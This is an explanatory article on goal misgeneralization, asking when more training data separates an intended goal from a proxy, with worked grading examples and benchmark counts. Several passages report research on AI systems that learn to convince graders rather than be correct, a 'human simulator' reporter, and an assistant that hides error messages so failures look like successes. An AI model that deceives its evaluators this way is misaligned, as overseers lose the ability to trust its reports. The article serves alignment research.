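# When more training data of the same kind separates an intended goal from its proxy

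## Goals, proxies and the two ways a dataset can grow

Developers train a machine-learning model by gathering examples of a task and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on them. Usually more than one rule would score well. If nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a model can score well by detecting either cows or grass, and the developers cannot tell from the score which it has learned. They can find out by testing the model on photographs of cows without grass, such as a cow on a beach.

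The same thing can happen with goals. A system designed to pursue one goal may learn to pursue another that coincided with it in training. Developers usually first propose collecting more data to fix this. That works in some cases, but in others no amount of data could solve the problem. A developer can learn a lot about which case applies before paying for the data.

### A model trained on graded answers

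In a hypothetical case, a company trains a language model to answer questions. The model writes an answer, a human grader marks it pass or fail, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the model to pursue or predict, which in this case is correct answers.

A *proxy* is a different goal or feature that agrees with the intended goal on most or all training examples. Proxy A is "give long answers". Most long answers in the company's data work through the problem and pass, while most short ones are guesses and fail. Occasionally, a grader passes a correct one-line answer or fails a wrong three-paragraph one. Each of these is a *decorrelating example*, one where the goal and proxy imply different answers and the label or reward follows the goal.

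Proxy B is "give answers the grader believes". No graded answer contradicts it, because the grade records what the grader believed. When the grader is right, the believed answer is also the correct one. When an answer fools the grader, it is wrong but still gets a good grade, so the example does not count as decorrelating. Proxy A is *imperfectly correlated* with the goal, while Proxy B is *perfectly correlated*, which means only that no example from the training distribution contradicts it.

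Both have real counterparts. Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons of answers and then use it to score a language model's output. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that such reward models commonly learn to associate length with quality, and the language models become wordy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures this bias using school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477). A reward model free of the bias would never prefer a wrong answer merely because it was longer. A training pair in which the shorter answer is right and the human picks it is a decorrelating example for proxy A.

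Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat proxy B formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine a model that learns to judge code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say", which differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. They call a model that predicts the evaluator an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then every model that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator because the grades do not rule it out, though the theorem does not establish how often real training would do so. The *International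 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some evidence that real training can produce a simulator. It mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses "proxy" to mean the training objective itself, the loss and data that developers optimize in place of what they really want, rather than a goal the model picks up during training.

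### Share and count

Suppose that 2% of the graded answers contradict proxy A. This fraction of decorrelating examples in the training distribution is the *share*, s. The expected number of them among N examples is the *count*, sN. If the company buys more grading with the same mix of questions, the same model writing the answers and the same graders, it gets *same-distribution data*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) states the condition that the mechanisms that generate and sample the data both stay the same.

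| Graded answers (N) | Share against proxy A | Expected count against proxy A | Grades that "long passes, short fails" gets right | Count against proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 98% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 98% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 98% | 0 |

Doubling N doubles the expected count and leaves the share unchanged. The actual count varies from batch to batch, and for 1,000 answers it will mostly fall between 11 and 29. For proxy B, the count is zero and stays zero when N doubles.

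The other way to grow a dataset is to change where the examples come from. The company could commission short correct answers and long wrong ones, which would raise s for proxy A. For proxy B, it would need labels that do not depend on what the grader believes, such as labels from a calculator for arithmetic questions. Adding a hundred wrong answers that would have fooled the grader, labeled with the calculator, would raise the count for proxy B above zero, which a million more ordinary grades cannot do.

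Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, has a version of this distinction. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level of a training environment non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. However often the agent plays such a level, it gets no training signal against pursuing the proxy; only distinguishing levels can provide one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly separate the number of examples from the number of distinct requirements those examples represent. With more examples, the learner learns more about requirements it has already encountered. A new requirement, such as "avoid rare hazards" for a self-driving car, can come with its own data and have substantial weight in training, however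 rare hazards are on the road.

### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the model acts incompetently. Their agent in the video game CoinRun ran skilfully past the coin it was supposed to fetch. They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but not later. These conditions are not sufficient, because what the model learns also depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies of its architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour a proxy when it uses simpler features or offers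 more frequent reward than the goal.

The phenomenon also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before computing. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?" Its behaviour fits the goal "ask at least one question, then compute", which the ten dialogues did not contradict and ten thousand more with two unknowns would not have contradicted either. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, which is close to proxy B, a coding system writes useful software until it finds a better way to get people to click "merge".

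Shah and colleagues use "goal misgeneralization" only for cases where the feedback was correct but consistent with several goals. They call it specification gaming when the feedback itself was wrong. If the company's model learns proxy A, that is goal misgeneralization. Proxy B is harder to classify because it depends on the grader. If the grader never errs on the training questions, the feedback is correct but incomplete. If some answers fool the grader, some of the rewards are wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. The difference should matter to a buyer of data, because more grades from a fallible grader will include more rewards for the proxy.

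*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned reward model. If developers improve the world model but leave a bias in the reward model, the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. More data from the same distribution could have the same effect if it adds skill without contradicting the proxy.

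### How far the likeness to shortcut learning goes

Researchers who work on classifiers call a closely related problem shortcut learning, or reliance on spurious correlations. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from elsewhere. In their toy experiment, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new images of the same kind but no better than chance once the researchers controlled for position.

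*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, groups examples by label and spurious attribute, so "cow on grass" is one group and "cow on sand" another. The cows on sand are a *minority group*, another name for decorrelating examples, because the proxy predicts the wrong label for them. Shah and colleagues count classifiers that rely on spurious attributes as cases of goal misgeneralization, including one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

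The analogy is loose in places, so evidence from classifiers needs some care when applied to agents. A policy acts on a goal over many steps and in situations that training never covered, while a classifier only uses a feature. Langosco and colleagues argue that skills can be formally separated from goals in reinforcement learning, because skills correspond roughly to understanding how the environment behaves and goals to the reward. They argue that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning.

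Evidence from toy mazes supports saying that a trained policy has a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch one kind of object in small mazes, or two kinds in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects, some of them new. Using a single score per object for each agent, they predicted which object in a held-out pair the agent would choose more often, and were right about 90% of the time. The training did not require such consistency. Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers and recommend never crediting them with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result.

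An agent also influences its own data, so the assumption that new data come from the same distribution is an idealization. The company's model writes the answers that the graders mark. Once it favours long answers, short correct ones appear less often in the next batch and long wrong ones perhaps more often, so s can rise or fall even though nobody changed the procedure.

### Two claims about more data

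The argument for collecting more data of the same kind is that a large dataset contains enough exceptions to teach the goal. A million grades include about 20,000 that contradict proxy A. A model that follows the goal gets all of these right, while one that follows the proxy gets them all wrong, so the goal fits the data strictly better and a capable learner should find it. Shah and colleagues partly support this argument. They observe that greater scale, in model size, data or computing power, often helps with robustness, and a wider range of training situations removed the problem in one of their test environments. But a wider range changes s as well as N, and they stress that it is hard to anticipate which variety will matter.

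The argument against more data helping is that if exceptions stay a fixed share of the dataset, the proxy does nearly as well in training as the goal, whatever the dataset's size. Ordinary training minimizes the mean loss over all examples. Suppose a share s of the N examples are exceptions, and each mistake has a loss of 1. A model that follows proxy A makes sN mistakes, so its mean loss is sN/N = s, which doesn't depend on N. If s is 0.02, the mean loss is 0.02 whether there are a thousand answers or a billion.

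Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for agents. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α ≤ ε, training may produce this policy. They say that this shows goal misgeneralization is possible, but that they do not model which policy training is more likely to produce. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the same point about driving. One model can have a lower average loss than another because it imitates human drivers slightly better on wide roads, even if it handles rare hazards much worse.

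Both pieces of arithmetic are right. The dispute is over how a gap of size s affects training. If training stops further than s from the best achievable score, the proxy is good enough. If it gets closer than that, the model must handle at least some of the exceptions, either by learning the goal or by *memorization*, which means fitting an example by incidental details that don't carry over to similar new examples. More data might help by bringing training closer to the optimum and by making memorization harder, since a model of fixed size would have more exceptions to memorize, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does.

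The two sides don't disagree about proxy B. The training data contains no examples where the proxy and the goal differ, so the proxy does exactly as well as the goal in training. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same problem in reward models, where many reward functions explain the same human preferences regardless of sample size.

Someone deciding whether to buy more data should therefore first test whether any example from the current source could contradict the proxy. If none could, they need a remedy other than more data from that source. If some do, they should count them and calculate how many the model would need. They should then use new examples that contradict the proxy to check whether the model has learned from the exceptions it saw or memorized them. The choice between more data, *reweighting* (giving minority-group examples more weight in the training loss) and new kinds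 of data depends on the results.

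## Test whether the proxy ever fails in training

To test a suspected proxy, a developer needs a rule for deciding whether a training example counts against it. This is simple when only one answer per example fits the proxy. It is harder for agents, because an agent can often pursue a proxy in several equally good ways, and only some of them may harm the intended goal.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

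Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal rule for agents. A level is one configuration of the training environment, such as a maze with the walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. The true goal and the proxy are two ways of giving rewards in the same level. In one of their environments, the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese under the true goal, and a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the top left corner under the proxy.

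Let V_R(π; θ) be the average return that policy π earns in level θ when the rewards come from the true goal R, and V_P(π; θ) its return when they come from the proxy P. The condition for a non-distinguishing level, that every policy optimal for P is also optimal for R, is then:

argmax V_P(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π; θ)

Here argmax means the set of policies with the highest return, and ⊆ means that the first set lies entirely inside the second. A level is *C-distinguishing*, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is optimal for P falls short of the best possible return under R by more than C:

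V_R(π; θ) < max V_R − C, for some π in argmax V_P

Suppose the cheese is 10 steps from the mouse and the corner is 10 steps away in the opposite direction. Rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, so going straight to the cheese is worth about 0.90. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy but gets nothing under the true goal, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below about 0.90. But the proxy gives a reward only once, so a mouse that runs to the corner and then goes back for the cheese, arriving at step 30, is also optimal for the proxy, and it loses only about 0.16 under the true goal. This is why the category's full name is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". Training in such a level penalizes some policies that pursue the proxy, but perhaps not the one the agent has.

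When C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither. For example, if the worst proxy-optimal policy loses 0.05 in a level and C is 0.1, the proxy does some harm there, but too little for the level to count as distinguishing.

The definitions are also asymmetric, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know only whether a level discourages pursuing the proxy at the goal's expense. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero under the true goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including running to the corner. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, even though a mouse that sits still does as well on the goal and fails the proxy. This means a developer can't count every unusual-looking level as a contradiction. If the cheese is moved out of the corner but lies on the only path there, a mouse that runs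 to the corner still gets the cheese.

### Applying the definitions to graded answers

In the example of the company that trains a model on graded answers, each answer can serve as a level with two possible actions, pass and fail. The true goal gives a reward of 1 for passing a correct answer or failing a wrong one. Proxy A rewards passing long answers and failing the rest, and proxy B rewards passing answers the grader would believe and failing the rest. Each answer has exactly one optimal mark under each proxy, so the complication about several optimal policies does not arise.

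| Answer | Correct mark | Proxy A's mark | Proxy B's mark | Actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Short and correct | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Long and wrong, grader sees the fault | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Short and wrong, grader sees the fault | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Long and wrong, grader misses the fault | fail | pass | pass | pass |
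| Short and wrong, grader misses the fault | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The table assumes that the grader believes every correct answer. The second and third rows are decorrelating examples for proxy A. The last two rows are distinguishing levels for proxy B under the formal definition, because proxy B disagrees with the correct mark there. But they provide no signal against proxy B, because the grade agrees with it. The definition depends on the reward the true goal would give, whereas the company can only train on what the grader recorded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward for the true goal in distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in just those cases.

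A developer therefore has to check whether the training distribution contains situations where the goal and the proxy disagree, and whether the labels in those situations follow the goal.

The developer should also count each graded answer, rather than each question, as a level. If each question is a level, nearly every one is distinguishing for proxy A, since someone could always write a long wrong answer to it. But a model whose long answers happen to be right would never get a penalty on those questions.

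### Three reasons why no example contradicts a proxy

Sometimes the process that produces the data never generates situations in which the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A developer can see from the level generator that it never puts the coin elsewhere, however many levels it produces. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials). No training level had separated colour from shape. In cases like these, developers can create the missing situation, as Langosco and colleagues did for their tests, but they have to change the generator.

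In other cases, the goal and its proxy conflict only in deployment. Suppose one person holds a public office the whole time the company is collecting grades. "Name the current office-holder" and "name this person" then give the same answer to every question about who holds the office. The answers differ once someone else takes over, and the company can't collect a real example before then. Langosco and colleagues borrow the term *experimental unidentifiability* for cases where two goals would call for different behaviour in some situation, but the agent doesn't meet such a situation until the test. Data from after the change would help, but it would come from a different distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy once they identify such levels, and say that other assumptions may be necessary if no such level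 is accessible before deployment.

The remaining possibility is that the situation does occur in training, but the label follows the proxy, as the grades do with proxy B.

### Labels that follow the proxy

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the best-known argument about such labels. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. After some sequences, the camera would still appear to show the diamond even though a thief has replaced it with a fake. To forecast the picture accurately, the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its computation. To extract this information, the developers add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on situations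 simple enough for humans to be confident of the answer.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into an answer that humans understand. The *human simulator*, a version of proxy B, works out what a human would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. If the humans were right about every training example, the two reporters have the same loss. They differ later, when the system considers a plan too sophisticated for humans to follow. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

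Learnable mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, as the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about evaluation simulators would suggest. Suppose graders wrongly pass 0.5% of the company's answers in a pattern that a model can learn. On 1,000 graded answers, a model that follows the goal disagrees with about 5 grades and a model that follows proxy B disagrees with none. On a million, the gap is about 5,000. More data therefore adds exceptions that count against the goal, whereas with proxy A the added exceptions count against the proxy. Random mistakes would not favour proxy B in this way, because neither model could predict when a grader would press the wrong button.

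*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains with a reward model built from human comparisons. In the paper's setting, the person sees only part of what happened and compares outputs according to what they believe happened. If what happened fully determines what the person sees, then even with infinitely many comparisons, the method favours the policies that score best according to the person's beliefs.

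Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A person who sees a log without errors thinks success is 80% likely, so they value the log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. They value a visible failure at −1. Lang and colleagues assume that the probability of a person preferring one output to another depends on the difference in value, d. In the simplest version of their formula, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Here d is 1.6, so the person prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 83% of the time. The correct figure would be 50%, because the two are equally bad. With 100 comparisons, the company would estimate the preference to within about 7 percentage points. With 10,000, the estimate would be within less than 1 point but still centred on 83%, so the extra data would make the company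 more certain of the wrong number. A hidden failure also scores as well as a successful installation, since both leave a clean log.

The result depends on what the person can see. Earlier work that Lang and colleagues cite shows that if the person sees everything and chooses in this way, enough comparisons identify the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In that case, more data of the same kind works. Graders could also learn to distrust clean logs, but that would change the labeling process.

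Even if the human simulator and the intended reporter have equal loss, training might still find the intended one. The predictor already represents what happened, so translating that representation may be easier to learn than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible, but they want a method that works in the worst case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides some experimental support. It describes models whose answers depend on whether the name "Alice" or "Bob" appears in the context, with Bob's answers untruthful on hard problems. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations, using only easy examples from Alice's contexts. To a significant extent, these probes could still identify the truth on hard examples in Bob's contexts, where the model's own output was false. *Evaluation-Conditioned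 Training* (2026) tries to use such latent knowledge by training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it can then act as if under an ideal evaluator.

This seems a good reason not to assume that training will produce a human simulator, but it doesn't support buying more grades. If the grades contain no mistakes, the two reporters fit them equally well, however large the dataset. If they do contain mistakes, the company needs a lower error rate as the dataset grows. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. Getting a billion examples without an error would require a rate of around 1 in a billion. They are fairly optimistic about reaching such rates, for instance by relabelling the few examples that influence the reporter most, which would improve existing labels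 rather than add more of the same data.

### None in the sample and none in the distribution

Developers often can't read the code that generates their data, so they look through a sample. Finding no contradictions in a sample is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose they draw n graded answers at random and none contradicts the proxy. If the true share of contradictions is s, the probability of this result is (1 − s)^n. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for s gives approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If the share were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one contradiction more than 95% of the time.

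For 10,000 answers, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a dataset of a billion answers could contain up to about 300,000 contradictions even though the sample had none. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would have to check three million answers. The approximation is very good at these sizes. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 2.995 in 10,000 here.

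The bound applies only if the sample was random and the checkers recognize the contradictions in it. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If checkers notice a fraction d of the contradictions, the bound becomes 3/(dn). With 10,000 answers and checkers who catch one contradiction in ten, the share could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or three million in a billion. Proxy B poses a more basic problem, because a checker with the same blind spots as the grader can't tell when a believable answer is wrong, and so can't check whether the answer's grade follows the goal.

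One genuine contradiction in a sample is enough to prove that a proxy is imperfectly correlated. To prove that the correlation is perfect, the developer can't rely on a sample alone and has to know something about how the data is produced, such as that the level generator always puts the coin in the same place or that the label records the grader's belief.

### When a contradiction still fits another proxy

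A developer who finds contradictions may conclude too quickly that the data favours the goal. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They suspected that the models used a proxy, assuming that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever it contains all the hypothesis's words. This proxy gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".

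In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they found 261 examples that contradict this proxy. But in 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit all 133 by learning that a negation in the premise alone means "contradiction", and keep using word overlap everywhere else. A narrower version of the proxy applies only when the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken string of words, and just 72 of the 261 examples contradict it. A model could learn from the other 189 that word overlap is unreliable and still rely on unbroken strings.

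Deliberately adding examples that contradict a proxy can also create new proxies. In one test, McCoy and colleagues added many artificial examples to the training data but left out passive sentences that imply the hypothesis. The language model BERT then got every example of the missing type wrong. They think this is because the added examples still included many passive sentences that don't imply the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned that passive sentences never do.

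The graded answers have the same weakness. Every grade that contradicts proxy A fits proxy B, because the grader believed every answer that passed and none that failed. The company could eliminate the preference for length and end up with a model that tries to convince the grader. An audit that only compares grades with length would correctly count a short wrong answer that fooled the grader as evidence against proxy A, but that answer isn't evidence for the goal.

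A developer can reduce this risk by asking, for each group of contradictions, what other simple rule would produce the same labels. But the list will be incomplete, and the developer won't test for the rules missing from it. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to which rules are missing. The four models that McCoy and colleagues examined did well on test examples from MNLI, but mostly scored below 10% on examples designed so that the suspected proxies would give the wrong label, where guessing would have scored 50%.

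In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fitted the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. A training level with the coin beyond such a wall would have contradicted "go to the wall" but still rewarded "move right". A developer who suspected only "go to the wall" would have counted that level as a success.

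## Count the decorrelating examples in a large dataset

A developer who has found one genuine contradiction still doesn't know whether the share s is one in ten or one in a million. They can find out by reading every example if there are only a few thousand. In a larger dataset, they need a program or a model to pick out likely exceptions, and then they read some of those. Every method misses some exceptions and wrongly includes other examples, so a count means little unless the developer says how they made it.

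### Written rules

If the proxy is easy to state, the developer can write it as a short program. For the company that trains a model on graded answers, the program could list every passing answer under 100 words and every longer answer that failed.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) used rules of this kind to count exceptions to two proxies. In MNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, they found 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not imply the hypothesis. In QQP (Quora Question Pairs), where the task is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, they found 247 pairs in which the questions use exactly the same words but have different meanings. An example would be "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs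 dumb or can some be smart?"

A program like this can search millions of examples, and anyone can rerun it. But its count depends on details that descriptions often leave out. McCoy and colleagues found 261 exceptions in MNLI using what sounds like the same rule, little more than a third of Tu's count. Differences in how the programs treat punctuation, capital letters or very short sentences could produce such a gap. McCoy and colleagues published all 261 pairs, so others can check them.

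The number of exceptions also depends on which words are used to detect the proxy. Another known proxy in MNLI is "a negation in the hypothesis means contradiction". *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and about 2.6% of the pairs that are not contradictions contain one of these. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) uses a list that includes "not", "don't" and "any", and reports 10.4%, about four times as many.

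A counting rule also needs a cut-off, but a model may rely on a proxy by degrees. Tu's strict rule excludes a pair if only nine of the hypothesis's ten words come from the premise, but a model that relies on overlap would probably treat that pair like one with all ten. In another measurement, Tu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80% of the words. A developer can count at several thresholds and report how quickly the number rises as the threshold falls.

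### Attribute labels and classifiers

Simple rules don't work for a proxy such as the background of a photograph. If people have labeled both the correct answer and the attribute the proxy uses, the developer can group the examples by the two labels and count each group. Sagawa and colleagues did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for hair colour, gender and other traits. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, who contradict the proxy "men are not blond".

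The count depends on how the developer states the proxy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the sizes of all four CelebA groups, including 71,629 women who are not blond. If the proxy is "women are blond and men are not", these women are exceptions along with the blond men, and the share of exceptions rises from 0.9% of the images to 45%. A model is unlikely to learn this two-sided rule, because it is wrong almost half the time, but it could easily learn that men are never blond. The developer should therefore count exceptions to the rule the model could plausibly follow, and count the exceptions in each direction separately.

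Idrissi and colleagues note that labeling an attribute for every example is expensive. One cheaper option is to use a related attribute that is already labeled. Sagawa and colleagues used "wearing lipstick" in place of gender when they trained a model to do well on every group, and this still helped considerably. It would give poor counts, though, because every blond woman without lipstick would be counted as a blond man.

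Another option is to label the attribute in a few thousand examples, train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest. Even a small error rate can make the count very inaccurate, because ordinary examples far outnumber the exceptions. CelebA has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. If a gender classifier is wrong 1% of the time, it labels about 229 of the women as men and misses 14 of the men, so the developer counts 1,602 blond men, of which 14% are false. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the count is about 2,460, and nearly half are false.

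A classifier can also err in the other direction. Suppose a developer trains it to recognize backgrounds using photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. It may learn to answer "grass" whenever it detects a cow, and so miss the cows on sand that the developer is looking for. To avoid this, the developer can balance the labeled examples so that cows appear in the same share of photographs for each background.

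### Examples that a weak model gets wrong

A developer can also train a model that can use only the proxy and list the examples it gets wrong. For MNLI, researchers have used a model with just seven input features, such as the overlap between the two sentences. For FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence, they have used one that receives only the claim. If such a model predicts the label well, the proxy is informative, and the model's mistakes should include the cases where the proxy fails.

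But the model's mistakes will also include many examples that don't contradict the proxy. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues listed about 200,000 MNLI examples, half the dataset, that the seven-feature model had never learned or had later forgotten. Low overlap, for instance, gives little indication of whether a pair is neutral or contradictory, so the model often has to guess. A wrong guess shows that the proxy was uninformative for that pair, not that the pair contradicts it. The developer can remove most of these cases by keeping only the model's high-confidence mistakes.

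These methods all require the developer to name the proxy first. To find exceptions to proxies that nobody had named, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a model and recorded which examples it classified correctly after each pass through the data. They called an example *forgettable* if the model got it right at some point and wrong later, or never got it right. The idea is that a model first learns the pattern that fits most examples, so it learns the exceptions late or keeps forgetting them. Similarly, Tu and colleagues found that BERT needed more than 15 passes to fit the high-overlap exceptions in MNLI closely.

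The number of forgettable examples depends heavily on the model. Of the 392,703 training pairs in MNLI, 63,390 (16%) were forgettable for a simple model that ignores word order, 46,740 (12%) for a small network that reads the words in order, and 17,748 (4.5%) for BERT. These figures don't count exceptions to a particular proxy. Even if the simple model's list contained all 727 of Tu's word-overlap exceptions, they would make up about 1% of it.

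The lists do contain more exceptions than a random sample would. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words the two sentences share by the number that appear in either. In MNLI as a whole, overlap averages 0.33 when the premise implies the hypothesis and 0.22 otherwise. Among the simple model's forgettable examples, it averages 0.26 when the premise implies the hypothesis and 0.30 otherwise. The improvement is much weaker for negation. The share of non-contradictions that contain a negation word rises only from 10.4% to 11.5%, while the share of contradictions that contain one falls from 31.5% to 9.9%. The list is therefore much richer in contradictions without negation, but hardly richer in pairs where a negation misleads.

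Idrissi and colleagues describe a related method that trains a model briefly and treats its mistakes as likely exceptions. If the developer stops training too early, the model has not learned the ordinary examples yet, and if they stop too late, it may have memorized the exceptions. The right stopping point varies a lot between datasets. Idrissi and colleagues tried 40 to 60 passes for one dataset and only one or two for MNLI.

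Mislabeled, ambiguous and unusually difficult examples also end up on such lists, so the lists are best for discovering proxies. A developer can read a few hundred examples, notice what they have in common, and write a rule to count examples with that feature.

### Counts from benchmark datasets

The table gives published counts for several datasets that researchers use to study proxies. MNLI is short for MultiNLI. Its N is smaller in the negation rows because Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the data and put only half of it in the training set.

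| Dataset | Decorrelating examples | N | Count | Share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but does not follow from it | about 393,000 | 727 | 0.185% | Tu and colleagues |
| MNLI | The same, with a different program | 392,702 | 261 | 0.066% | McCoy and colleagues |
| MNLI | Hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, but does not follow | 392,702 | 72 | 0.018% | McCoy and colleagues |
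| MNLI | Hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, but does not follow | 392,702 | 58 | 0.015% | McCoy and colleagues |
| QQP | Two questions with the same words but different meanings | about 364,000 | 247 | 0.068% | Tu and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis contains a negation but follows from the premise | 206,175 | 1,521 | 0.74% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis contains a negation but is neutral | 206,175 | 1,992 | 0.97% | Idrissi and colleagues |
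| CelebA | Blond men | 162,770 | 1,387 | 0.85% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 4,795 | 56 | 1.2% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 4,795 | 184 | 3.8% | Same dataset |

McCoy's three rows overlap. The 58 pairs are included in the 72, which are included in the 261, so adding the rows would count some pairs three times. In the narrowest kind, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, as with the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The artist slept."

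Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Because they chose these percentages, the share of exceptions doesn't show how often real photographs contradict the proxy.

Later papers often swap the names of these groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the 56 images as landbirds on water and the 184 as waterbirds on land, as does the table by Idrissi and colleagues. Both versions satisfy the 95% rule, but Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that its smallest group is waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) confirm this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A developer who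 relied on the swapped names to enlarge the smallest group would collect pictures of landbirds on water instead of waterbirds on land.

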